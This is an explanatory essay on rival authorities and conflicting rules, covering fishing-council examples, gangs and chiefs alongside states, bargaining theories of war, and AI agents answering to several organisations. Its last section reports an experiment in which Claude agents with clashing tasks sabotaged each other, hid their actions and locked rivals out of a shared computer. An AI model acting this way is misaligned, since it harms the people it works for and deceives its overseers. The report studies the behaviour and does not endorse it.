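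Conflicting orders make disobedience harder to interpret. The skipper knows both rules and could follow either, so by the behavioural test she rejects whichever one she breaks. But her choice shows which council she puts first, and she might have willingly followed the rule she broke if the other council hadn't existed.

### An agent with an owner and a platform

Suppose an LLM agent sells a skipper's fish through an online market. The skipper has told it to accept the highest bid on each catch at six o'clock, before the fish spoils. The market forbids sales to buyers whose identity it hasn't checked. On most days the highest bidder has passed the check and the agent can obey both rules, but the rules conflict when the highest bidder hasn't passed.

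A program can find this conflict before the agent starts work. It looks for pairs of rules that give opposite instructions about the same act, then tests whether the conditions of both can hold at once. If the market checked only buyers of shellfish, and the skipper never caught shellfish, her rule and the market's would never apply at the same time.

Researchers who study such conflicts usually sort rules into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a tool by Aires and colleagues that extracts rules from written contracts and looks for conflicts between any two of these types. An agent can comply with both rules in some of these conflicts. If the skipper had only permitted sales to unchecked buyers, the agent could have satisfied everyone by turning those buyers down. It can't do so when one rule requires what another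 prohibits, or when it can't fulfil two obligations at the same time.

If the market's rule takes priority, the agent refuses the unchecked buyer. The skipper could narrow her rule to bids from checked buyers, and the agent would then accept the best of those bids. Or she and the market could revise the rules together, for instance by letting the sale go ahead while the market holds the fish until the buyer passes the check.

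*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) takes a blunter approach. It assumes that an agent with conflicting rules must drop some of them permanently, and its method chooses which ones before the agent starts work, so that the agent doesn't have to resolve the conflict later. But an agent that had dropped the skipper's rule would have no instruction to sell fish, even on days when the rules didn't conflict.

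All these methods need somebody to decide which rule gives way, which is easy when both rules come from the same source. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) gives the example of a sister who said weeks ago not to help her cook and now asks for help with the vegetables. The obvious solution is to follow her latest instruction. The same principle would make two councils compete, because each could keep reissuing its rule to make it the latest.

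The legal theorist Hamner Hill used a separate term, normative competition, for conflicts between rules from distinct systems, according to *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017). *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) points out that a community can settle conflicts between rules only as far as it has agreed on how to rank those rules. Two authorities that both claim final authority disagree about the ranking itself, so logic cannot settle their dispute.

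### Ways of sharing authority

Most overlaps between authorities never lead to conflict. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* gives the example of a person who, on an ordinary day, does chores under one set of rules at home and then drives to work under traffic law and an unwritten etiquette among drivers. The table shows how two councils might share a lake.

| Arrangement | On the lake | Who has the last word |
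|---|---|---|
| Division by subject | One council governs fishing and the other governs the harbour | Each council, on its own subject |
| Delegation | The lake council lets a shore council choose its own fishing days | The lake council |
| Tolerated coexistence | Each council denies the other's authority but doesn't try to stop it | They have left it unsettled |
| Exclusive claims | Each council claims every boat and tells skippers to ignore the other | Both claim it |

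A real arrangement can combine several of these, and it can change over time. A harbour council that bans long boats to save space has also decided who can fish in deep water, and the fishing council may object. A shore council that has chosen its own fishing days for fifty years may come to see that power as its right, and refuse to give it up when the lake council wants it back.

Russia had an arrangement of the last kind in 1917. After the tsar fell, leaders of the Duma, the parliament, formed a provisional government, while workers and soldiers in Petrograd elected a council, or soviet. The soviet told soldiers to obey the Duma's military commission except where its orders conflicted with the soviet's own. Under this priority rule, much like the one for the fish seller, each soldier knew whose orders to follow. But it gave the soviet final authority over the soldiers, which no government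 could accept for long.

The sociologist Charles Tilly called this situation multiple sovereignty in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978). On his account, it arises when challengers make a claim to govern that is incompatible with the existing government's, a significant part of the population commits to the challengers, and the government can't or won't suppress them. The decisive moment comes when people who used to obey the government receive incompatible orders from the two sides and obey the challengers, for example by paying them taxes.

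These conditions are partly circular, since a rival government that nobody obeyed would hardly be a government. They are more useful for telling a rival system from a protest. The breakaway council is a rival in Tilly's sense only if a good number of skippers land the 6 units it demands and the old council fails to stop them.

### Rebels who govern

In *Rebelocracy* (2016), Arjona found a good deal of shared authority in Colombia's civil war. Her evidence comes from years of fieldwork and covers communities, armed groups and individuals. She distinguishes disorder, where civilians can't tell what the fighters will do next, from order, where both sides know what to expect. Where there is order, the rebels either intervene in most local affairs, which she calls "rebelocracy", or do much less and leave the rest to state officials or other local leaders, which she calls "aliocracy". In an aliocracy,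 two authorities at war with each other may therefore govern the same village.

Rebels usually prefer order because governing helps them hold territory and brings them supplies and recruits, as a review of Arjona's book explains (LSE, 2018). They prefer to rule broadly for the same reason. But Arjona argues that villagers are more likely to resist if they already have effective and respected institutions, particularly for settling disputes, and that rebels may then accept less control.

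Arjona argues that disorder comes from short time horizons, which armed groups usually have when they are fighting others for control. The same reasoning applies to the skipper whose business may not survive the season. Suppose a rebel group must spend 4 to set up a village court that brings in 1 every later season. If the group values each season at 0.9 times the one before, the court's returns are worth 9 and the group builds it. If the group also has only an even chance of holding the village from one season to the next, the weight falls to 0.45, the returns are worth about 0.8, and the group does better by looting.

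This effect is hard to separate from the fighting itself, which makes life unpredictable for villagers whatever the rebels plan. Still, the argument implies that a weak or distant rival harms local order much less than one that might soon take over.

### Gangs and police in Medellín

*Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) found that more police meant more gang rule in Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city. This counts against the view that gangs govern because the state is absent. Medellín has more than 350 gangs, known as combos, with one in almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. Most of their income comes from selling drugs. Many also stop fights, collect debts, punish thieves and settle quarrels between neighbours, and charge a weekly fee of about $1 for a household or $2 for a business.

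The city has a capable government too, so residents often have two authorities to turn to. In a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, people in 31% of neighbourhoods said the gang responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did. Only 46% of respondents agreed their neighbourhood would be better off without its gang.

To study how gangs react to the state, Blattman and colleagues used the borders created in 1987, when the city council divided Medellín's six districts into sixteen. They couldn't simply compare neighbourhoods with many and few police, because the city may send more police to where gangs are strongest. Police stations and dispute-resolution offices served only their own district, so two neighbouring blocks on either side of a new border could happen to be at very different distances from the offices responsible for them. The median difference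 was about 400 metres. Between the 1980s and 2017, the number of police per resident more than doubled, and annual spending on civilian security rose from about $2 a person to more than $50.

By 2019, residents of blocks that were 400 metres closer to the state reported about 24% more governing by gangs. They also reported about 11% more governing by the state, though that increase could be due to chance. In many pairs, both blocks probably belonged to the same gang, which must have put more effort into the block nearer the police.

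Gang leaders had already offered an explanation. Governing protects the drug trade, they said, because a quiet street gives the police less reason to visit, and grateful neighbours don't inform. Blattman and colleagues turned this into a model in which a larger state presence has two opposite effects on a gang. It takes away customers for the gang's protection, which makes governing less profitable. It also puts drug profits at risk, which can make governing more valuable as a defence. In a simplified form, the gang governs more when

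*mD* > *c*,

where *D* is the drug profit at stake, *m* is how much the added state presence increases the share of that profit that a little more governing protects, and *c* is the loss of customers. If *m* is 0.05 and *c* is 2, a gang with drug profits of 100 governs more when the state moves closer, and a gang with profits of 20 governs less.

The survey fits this prediction fairly well. Gangs responded most strongly where the geography of the 1980s and 1990s, such as closeness to wealthy areas, predicted a profitable drug trade, and hardly responded where it predicted very little profit. But in the simplest version of the model, *m* is positive only if the gang already governs more than the state, and in most neighbourhoods residents reported the reverse. This makes the model a less natural explanation of the average result, though it doesn't refute the model, because survey answers aren't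 the quantities in it.

The gang leaders seem to have been wrong to expect gratitude for governing. In areas near drug markets, being closer to the state lowered residents' opinion of both the gang and the state, even though the gang governed more. Keeping the police away is the more plausible motive, but nobody could test it directly because Medellín has no records of where its police go. Blattman and colleagues also had no block-by-block data on gangs from before 1987, and had to assume that the council hadn't drawn the new borders around gang territory.

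The response along the 1987 borders developed over three decades, but a two-year experiment produced no such response. The city sent more civilian staff, but no extra police, to dozens of small neighbourhoods. On average, this did not change how well the state governed or how much the gangs governed.

Gang rule grew alongside the state, but when the researchers looked for cooperation between gangs and officials, they found only patrol officers who took money to leave a gang alone. The gangs weren't trying to replace the city government either. They avoided murders and open wars because these bring in specialised police units, which are hard to bribe or frighten. Medellín's gangs therefore hold an authority that the state doesn't accept but hasn't removed, which is closer to tolerated coexistence than to multiple sovereignty.

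### Chiefs and constitutions

Village chiefs in Africa also govern alongside a state, and their authority is often older than the state's. They allocate land, judge disputes and organise work on schools and wells. Henn (2022), in *Complements or Substitutes?*, found that whether a stronger state weakens chiefs depends on whether the constitution gives them a role.

The method inspired the similar one used in Medellín. Henn mapped the boundaries and headquarters of about 5,700 administrative units in 28 countries. He then compared villages within 5 kilometres of an internal boundary, where villages on one side were further from the officials responsible for them. Surveys from 2005 to 2015 recorded how often people had contact with their chiefs and how influential, trustworthy and honest they thought the chiefs were.

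In countries whose constitutions recognise chiefs, such as Ghana and South Africa, people thought more highly of their chiefs where the state was closer. The opposite was true in countries whose constitutions don't recognise chiefs, such as Henn's examples of Mali and Nigeria.

Henn suggests that recognition changes both chiefs' resources and who gets the credit. Recognised chiefs usually receive a state salary and sometimes materials for local projects, so they can do more where the state is strong. When a chief and an official build a well together, villagers can't easily tell whose work it was, so they praise or blame both. An unrecognised chief depends on villagers' contributions and competes with the state for them, so he gains by stepping in where the state fails.

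Recognising chiefs has a drawback for remote villages. Distance from the state reduced literacy, wealth and access to water almost three times as much in countries that recognise chiefs as in countries that don't. Henn argues that an independent chief can make up for an absent state, while one who relies on the state's money fails where the state does.

Countries didn't adopt their constitutions at random, so those that recognise chiefs may differ in other ways. Henn checked the most likely differences, including democracy and colonial history, and found that they didn't explain the result. He couldn't separate the effect of recognition from that of pay, because nearly all recognised chiefs receive a salary and few others do. His main measure is what villagers think of a chief, which is only indirect evidence of how the chief and the state treat each other.

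No constitution recognises Medellín's gangs, yet they governed more where the state was closer. Chiefs and gangs may respond differently to the state because they earn their income differently. A chief without a salary loses income when villagers turn to the state, whereas a gang loses little protection income and has a drug trade to defend. Two authorities can therefore both grow because they cooperate, or because one is protecting itself from the other.

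### What turns coexistence into rivalry

Exclusive claims are the best-supported cause of rivalry, though the evidence is indirect. Tilly's definition of rivalry includes exclusive claims, so his theory isn't evidence that they cause it. In Henn's more informative comparison, a stronger state no longer reduces chiefs' influence when the state accepts that they have a place in government, which removes a reason to compete. But neither Henn nor Blattman and colleagues followed two authorities from peaceful coexistence into open rivalry.

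Rival authorities should find it harder to coexist when they claim something they can't divide. Two councils can split a catch, for example, but they can't both have the final say over the catch limit. World Politics Review describes a standoff in the Nigerian city of Kano between Muhammadu Sanusi II, the emir, and a rival for the throne, which only one man can hold. The dispute is also a proxy battle between Nigeria's federal government and the Kano state government, so the authorities that might have settled it are on opposite sides. One case can't show how much the throne's indivisibility matters, especially since a claimant might give up his claim in exchange for money or another office.

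The effect of a change in relative strength is unclear. A council that has grown stronger may stop tolerating its neighbour, and the neighbour may act before it gets any weaker. In Medellín, however, the state expanded its security forces for decades, and gangs responded by keeping better order. Arjona's work suggests that local order suffers when armed groups are actively contesting control, but those groups are already rivals. Shifts in power do more to explain why rivals go to war.

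Without a shared way to decide disputes, nobody can rank the councils' orders, so each new disagreement becomes a test of which council skippers will obey. This follows from the logic of conflicting rules, but none of these studies isolates the effect of this lack. Recognition may give chiefs and officials a forum for their disagreements, such as Ghana's House of Chiefs, but it also brings salaries and shared credit. A direct test would add a court to some pairs of authorities and leave other pairs without one.

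### AI agents that answer to several organisations

Many AI agents already work under more than one organisation's rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

The skipper's selling agent could fall under all three of their categories in a day. Within her own business, she governs every agent and can change any rule, which they call singular governance. The market has federated governance, in which several organisations use agents under rules that all of them have accepted and that no seller or buyer can change alone. On the open internet, her agent may deal with a stranger's agent when no authority governs both, and the only common rules are standards that their owners have chosen to adopt.

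The market can set out in its terms whose rule takes precedence, so an owner who dislikes the identity check can argue with the market or sell elsewhere. Nobody decides this for the open internet. If the skipper's agent must keep a record of every conversation and the buyer's agent must not allow recording, they can only call off the deal or break a rule.

Such conflicts are probably still uncommon. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that few deliberately connected agents to one another. Most agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits. But consumers' own agents had started to use companies' services, and those agents don't go through the approval process that a company's agents do.

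The usual penalties also work differently on agents. Reid and colleagues note that an agent's identity is temporary and that it can't be threatened with dismissal or legal liability. A market can shut out a selling agent, but the owner can start another copy under a new name, so the market has more reason to penalise the owner. A conflict between an owner's rules and a market's rules is therefore mostly a dispute between the owner and the market.

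Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that the European Union, the United States and China are developing incompatible systems of AI governance, and that some of the conflicts are irreconcilable. If one country demands more testing than another, a company can do the extra tests and satisfy both. Extra work doesn't solve the problem if one government orders the company to hand over an agent's records and another forbids it to send them abroad. The company may still be able to avoid that conflict by running separate agents in each country and keeping their records apart, which divides authority by territory.

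None of the experiments discussed so far tests what AI agents do when two governments claim them. An experimenter could put both councils on Rehm's lake, one with a maximum catch of 5 units and the other with a minimum of 6, so that every agent had to disobey one of them. If the agents always obeyed whichever council imposed the larger fine, fear would explain their choice. If they kept obeying an elected council after its rival raised the fines, that would be better evidence that they saw one authority as legitimate, provided the result held when the wording changed.

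## Why rival systems fight when a settlement would cost less

Two councils that both claim the final say over a lake can agree to divide it or fight until one gives up. Fighting wrecks boats and wastes fishing days, so whoever wins, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same result beforehand. Yet rival authorities sometimes fight even when both foresee the losses.

### What a fight is worth

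Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out this puzzle for states, but it applies equally well to councils. Suppose the lake is worth 1. If the councils fight, the old council wins all of it with probability *p*, and fighting costs the old council *c*<sub>A</sub> and the breakaway council *c*<sub>B</sub>. The old council can then expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a fight, and the breakaway council can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both do better than that if they agree to give the old council any share between

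*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a fight costs each of them $20. Each can expect $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. One side's share can therefore fall anywhere between $30 and $70. The width of this range, $40, is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a split that both prefer exists whenever fighting costs anything.

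However unequal the two sides are, there is a range of splits that both prefer to fighting. If the old council would win nine fights out of ten and fighting would do each side harm worth 0.05 of the lake, both prefer any split that gives the council between 0.85 and 0.95 of the lake. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of a war has to show why the two sides couldn't agree on a split that was better for both. It isn't enough to say that each side expected to gain more than it lost, or that no higher authority was there to stop them.

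Fearon's argument treats each side as a single rational decision-maker that doesn't enjoy gambling. But a council leader who keeps the winnings while his skippers lose their boats may prefer a fight to any split. Fearon leaves out such leaders, and irrational ones, although he thinks both are important causes of war.

### Hidden strength

A council may not know how strong its rival is. Suppose the breakaway council is equally likely to be weak, with a 30% chance of winning a fight, or strong, with a 70% chance, and only it knows which. Each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the lake by fighting, so a weak breakaway council will accept as little as 25% of the lake, and a strong one as little as 65%.

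If the old council offers 0.65, it avoids a fight and keeps 0.35. If it offers 0.25, a weak rival accepts and the council keeps 0.75, but a strong rival fights and the council can expect 0.25. When the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer leaves the council with 0.5 on average, so it makes that offer despite the 50% chance of a fight. It would make the high offer only if it thought its rival was at least 80% likely to be strong.

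A strong rival would like to tell the old council that it is strong, but a weak one would make the same claim to get a better offer. In a similar model by Fearon, one side doesn't know how much the other would mind the losses from a war. Letting the second side say whatever it likes before it receives an offer doesn't change the risk of war, at least when the first side doesn't choose its demand at random. To be convincing, a signal has to involve a loss that a weak rival wouldn't accept, and sending such a signal can itself start a fight. A small group may even fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue.

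The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is Fearon's main example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. It repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians made no real concessions because they didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan couldn't easily correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost the advantage.

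Fearon admits a weakness in this account. If leaders often misjudge each other's military strength, an opponent's firmness should sometimes convince them that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this. Leaders do commonly revise their estimates of how willing an opponent is to fight, which suggests that hidden resolve matters more than hidden strength.

Hidden information also explains the start of a war better than its length, because fighting shows each side what the other can do. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually know each other well. Britain's decision to fight Germany in 1939 is even harder to explain by hidden information. British leaders made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure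 how much Hitler wanted. They went to war after they became more certain of his aims, because they were unwilling to give him what he wanted.

### Things that two sides cannot share

Some prizes, such as the throne of Kano, are hard to divide. But Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, because the side that gives way can accept money or something else it values in return. The sides can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, nobody seems to have proposed that the rival princes take turns, but Fearon blames convention and domestic politics for that rather than the nature of a throne.

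Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible prize is never a separate cause of war. Suppose two claimants each have an even chance of winning a throne worth 1, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. A fight is then worth 0.45 to each. Tossing a coin gives them the same chances without that loss, so it is worth 0.5 to each, and both should prefer it. But once the coin is tossed, the loser has nothing, while a fight is still worth 0.45 to him, so he fights unless something binds him to the result. Both claimants prefer the toss to war, but neither can trust the other to accept the result, so Powell treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem.

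The same problem arises if attacking first gives a council an advantage. Suppose each council would win the lake 60% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if its rival did, and each would lose the equivalent of 5% of the lake's value by fighting. A council that attacks first can expect to end up with 55% of the lake's value, so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least 55% of the lake. The councils can't both have that much. If each lost 15% by fighting instead, each would need only 45%, and an equal split would hold.

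Fearon thinks the advantage of attacking first is seldom large enough to cause a war on its own. Europe's leaders believed in 1914 that striking first would help them greatly, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. A first-strike advantage is more likely to make an existing dispute harder to settle, because fewer ways of dividing what is in dispute would keep both sides from attacking.

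### A rival that is growing stronger

Shifts in power can cause a war between two sides that know everything about each other. Suppose the lake is worth 1 in each of two seasons, and whoever wins a fight keeps it for both seasons. Each side loses 0.05 by fighting. The old council has a 0.8 chance of winning this season, but skippers are joining its rival, and the council's chance will fall to 0.4 by next season.

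If the old council fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.55. To persuade it to wait, the breakaway council can offer at most the whole lake this season, which is worth 1. But next season the breakaway council could expect 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 from a fight, so it won't settle for less than 0.55 of the lake. That leaves at most 0.45 for the old council, so waiting is worth at most 1.45 to it, and it fights now.

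Both councils would have preferred a different deal to a fight. If the old council took the whole lake this season and 0.6 of it next season, it would get 1.6 and its rival 0.4, compared with the 1.55 and 0.35 they can expect from fighting. But the old council knows that by next season the breakaway council will be strong enough to demand at least 0.55, not the 0.4 it promised to accept. If the old council's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.6, its rival could credibly promise to leave it 0.65 next season. The old council could then get as much as 1.65 by waiting, which is more than the 1.55 it expects from fighting, so the two could settle.

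More generally, if a side's chance of winning is *p*<sub>1</sub> now and *p*<sub>2</sub> later, and fighting costs each side *c*, it fights when

2*p*<sub>1</sub> − *c* > 1 + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*.

A council whose chance of winning is now 0.8 will fight if it expects that chance to fall below 0.5. Powell derives a more general version of this condition, in which bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the two sides would together lose by fighting. In the example, the rising council can expect 0.35 if it fights now and 0.55 if it waits a season. That gain of 0.2 is larger than the 0.1 the two sides would together lose by fighting.

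The old council fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, and it can have this motive even if it doesn't fear an attack next season. Fearon finds the same motive in Germany before the First World War. German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

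A concession can shift power. If the breakaway council asks only for a small island that controls the entrance to the harbour, the old council may refuse because losing the island would leave it open to larger demands. In 1939, Stalin asked Finland to cede some tiny islands, which he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more. The two countries then fought the Winter War, which neither had wanted.

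Fearon and Powell chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases can't tell us how often wars start this way. Both writers were also describing states, which have no authority above them. A national government or a court that can punish broken promises would remove much of the problem for two councils on a lake.

### How shortage changes the bargain

Shortage reduces the value of winning as well as the value of peace, so people's need for what is left doesn't alone explain why shortage would cause fights. Suppose the old council's chance of winning is 0.8 this season and 0.6 next season, so the two councils would normally settle. In a poor season, the lake is worth only 0.4. Fighting also costs less, 0.02 instead of 0.05, because skippers who fight give up less fishing income. Economists call this lost income the opportunity cost of fighting.

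| Seasons | Old council expects by fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 1.55 | 1.65 | settlement |
| This one poor, the next normal | 1.10 | 1.05 | fight |
| Both poor | 0.62 | 0.66 | settlement |

A temporary shortage leads to a fight because the breakaway council has little to offer this season, but the winner would still gain a healthy lake next season. The old council would fight even if the cost had stayed at 0.05. If the shortage is permanent, every amount shrinks in proportion and the councils settle as they do in normal times.

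In *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) use a formal model to show that civil wars begin after a sudden loss of income because people then have less to lose by fighting. The same reason is often given for why poor countries have more civil wars, but the model shows that it doesn't explain this, since there is also less to win in a poor country.

In *Mutual fear and civil war*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) consider what happens when neither side can see exactly how bad things are. A council that has had a terrible season may suspect that its rival has too, and that the rival now has little to lose by attacking. Attacking first then looks safer, and the rival can reason the same way. They argue that people who only want security can therefore behave like aggressors in a bad year and live in peace in a good one.

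Powell counts Acemoglu and Robinson's account of democratic reform as another case of shifting power, because the people are strong only while an economic downturn leaves them with little to lose by revolting.

### An armed peace

Two councils at peace may still have to pay for guards against each other. Suppose they are equally strong and split a lake worth 1 a season for two seasons, and each pays 0.05 a season for guards. Peace is then worth 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 to each. If they fight at once, each has an even chance of holding the whole lake for both seasons and pays for guards only in the first, so fighting is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Both therefore prefer to fight. Each would get 1 if both dismissed their guards, but neither can trust the other to do so.

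Powell describes a separate route to war, in which continually deterring a rival costs more than trying to eliminate it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* models a related idea. In the model, two states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only up to a point, because a state that pays for arms to deter an attack benefits less from the existing peace.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, considers groups with no authority above them, each dividing its effort between producing things and fighting over resources. He argues that they can go on living side by side only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each group's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. If either condition fails, the arrangement breaks down into formless disorder or into something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

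The first condition concerns how decisive fighting is. In a simplified version, two councils spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. The ratio between their shares of the lake next season is the ratio between their fighting efforts this season, raised to a power *m*. A lead shrinks if *m* is below 1 and grows if *m* is above 1. Suppose one council starts with 1.5 times the other's resources. If *m* is 0.5, its lead shrinks to 1.22 times and then to 1.11 times. If *m* is 2, its lead grows to 2.25 times and then to about 5 times, and the council soon holds almost the whole lake.

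Shortage matters for the second condition. Suppose each council catches 20 units of fish, uses the equivalent of 5 on fighting and needs 14 to keep its skippers in business, leaving 1 to spare. If each catch falls to 17, only 12 are left after fighting. A council could fight less, but then its rival would take more of the lake. In this model, a permanent shortage is dangerous even though it makes the prize smaller, because it can leave a council with too little fish to both fight and keep its skippers in business.

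The result depends on treating each group as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, allows for the difficulty of getting a group's members to act together and finds the opposite, that rivals can coexist even when fighting is highly decisive and agents need a high income. One likely reason is that a skipper who shares any winnings with the whole group would rather leave the fighting to others, which limits the fighting. Both results are theoretical, and neither measures how decisive fighting is in a real dispute.

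### Bad harvests, falling prices and civil war

Civil wars offer some evidence on whether a loss of income makes fighting more likely. As in the study of rain and democracy, researchers look for losses caused by outside events, such as bad weather or a change in world prices.

In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas found that when the price of coffee fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence in Colombia increased most in the areas that grew the most coffee. They attribute this to lower wages, which made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. But when the price of oil rose, violence increased in the oil region, where local governments had more revenue for armed groups to seize. Coffee prices mainly affect the cost of fighting because coffee employs many people, whereas oil prices mainly affect how much money the winner can take.

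Results across countries are less clear. *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, a working paper, describes some studies in which higher export prices sharply reduced the risk of new conflicts, which fits the opportunity-cost theory. In others, higher prices raised the risk, which fits the idea that people fight for control of a richer state. The paper finds that these results change with the definition of conflict and the sample of countries, and warns that journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

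Later evidence mostly supports the opportunity-cost theory for farm goods. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Blair and colleagues (2021). On average, higher farm prices reduced armed conflict in the places that produced the goods, while higher prices for oil, gas and hand-mined minerals increased it. However, the one study in the meta-analysis that tested whether farm prices affect the outbreak of full civil war found little effect.

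Ciccone argues that the exception comes from how that study measured prices. An index of a country's export prices weights each export by its importance. Suppose a country earns half its export income from coffee and half from cotton. If the price of coffee drops by 20%, an index with fixed weights falls by about 10%. But if unrest has already disrupted the coffee harvest and cut coffee's share of exports to a fifth, an index with up-to-date weights falls by only about 4%. The second index mixes changes in prices with changes in what the country sells, and the changes in what it sells may result from the same troubles that lead to war.

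Ciccone compared the methods using data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Ciccone counted a war only if a government was fighting over its own territory or power and at least 1,000 people died in battle within a year. With fixed weights, a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) lowered the chance of a new civil war by about 30%. With weights that changed over time, the estimated effect was generally less than half as large and could easily have been due to chance.

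Fixed weights are a sensible choice, and the main result changes little whether Ciccone takes them from a single year or averages them over the whole period. But the conclusion still depends on how researchers build the price index, which makes it less secure than one that holds under any reasonable method. The estimated effect was larger in sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, but it only just passed or narrowly missed the usual test for statistical significance. The data end in 2007.

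Studies of rainfall have a similar problem. Ciccone, in *Transitory Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, notes that an unusually wet or dry year is normally followed by an ordinary one. If a region that usually gets 100 units of rain gets 130 one year and 100 the next, its rainfall has dropped by almost a quarter without any drought. A researcher who looks only at the year-to-year change would count this as a bad shock. Ciccone warns that this mistake can make droughts appear to raise the risk of civil conflict when in fact they lower it.

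A loss of income leads to violence only in some places. Besley and Persson, in *The Logic of Political Violence*, compared each country with itself over time and found that shocks to wages and foreign aid were associated with political violence only where institutions were "noncohesive", which roughly means that whoever holds power can keep most of the benefits. The finding fits the bargaining theory. Where a government has to share with its opponents anyway, they have less to gain by overthrowing it and more reason to believe that it will keep a promise. *A Conditional Model of Local Income Shock and Civil Conflict*, by Buhaug, Croicu and colleagues, makes a related criticism that purely economic accounts do little to explain why only some losses of income lead to collective violence. Its explanation also includes grievances that people share because of how their society treats them.

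These studies suggest that a temporary fall in farm incomes makes civil war somewhat more likely, mainly in countries whose institutions already give people a reason to fight. They are weaker evidence about scarcity itself, because a coffee farmer loses income when the price falls even if coffee is plentiful, and a failed harvest can raise prices for farmers who still have something to sell. Low wages alone also don't explain why a government fails to pay potential rebels to stay at home. The explanation still has to include hidden information or a promise that nobody can enforce.

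### Three agents and one program

The same theory may help to predict how AI systems will deal with one another. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems, draws on game theory and international relations. Experiments on conflict between LLM agents are rarer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one that the company ran on its own Claude models after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

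In each run, three copies of one model worked for four hours on separate computers. Each had instructions to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth computer, but each had to use a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Only one version could be in use at a time, so the copies couldn't settle the conflict by sharing, and they had no instructions about whose version to use.

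Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them into four groups by how they ended. In some episodes, one agent won by force, usually by shutting the others out of the shared computer. In others, all but one agent gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. In the rest, the conflict was still unresolved at the end.

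With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. When Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled, it was usually within two hours. In many truces, the agents left messages explaining their conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and then admitted that it had behaved badly.

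The fighting began because the agents didn't know each other's instructions and mistook a clash of orders for hostility. This was not hidden information in Fearon's sense, since the agents had little reason to conceal their instructions and the conflict often ended once they explained them. A council that finds its nets cut might make the same mistake if it didn't know that another council had ordered its own skippers to clear the water.

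The truces are harder to explain by self-interest. At most one of the three agents could complete its task, so an agent that followed only its instructions should have kept fighting as long as it had any chance of winning. The newer models seem to have given weight to something else, such as the damage they were doing or what the people in charge would want. Training could have produced this without the models calculating what they would lose by fighting. Anthropic suggests that settling depends partly on whether a model considers the other agents' goals, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

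The 98% figure also overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent shut the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. That agent had still used force, and the others may have agreed because they had already lost. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at cooperating, and that they can act forcefully sooner.

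The experiment also does not show how different companies' models would treat one another, because all three agents in a run were copies of one model. Anthropic found elsewhere in the same research that copies tend to make the same choices. In one repeated game, the copies all stopped cooperating at the same moment. If one copy is inclined to offer a truce, the other two are probably inclined to accept it.

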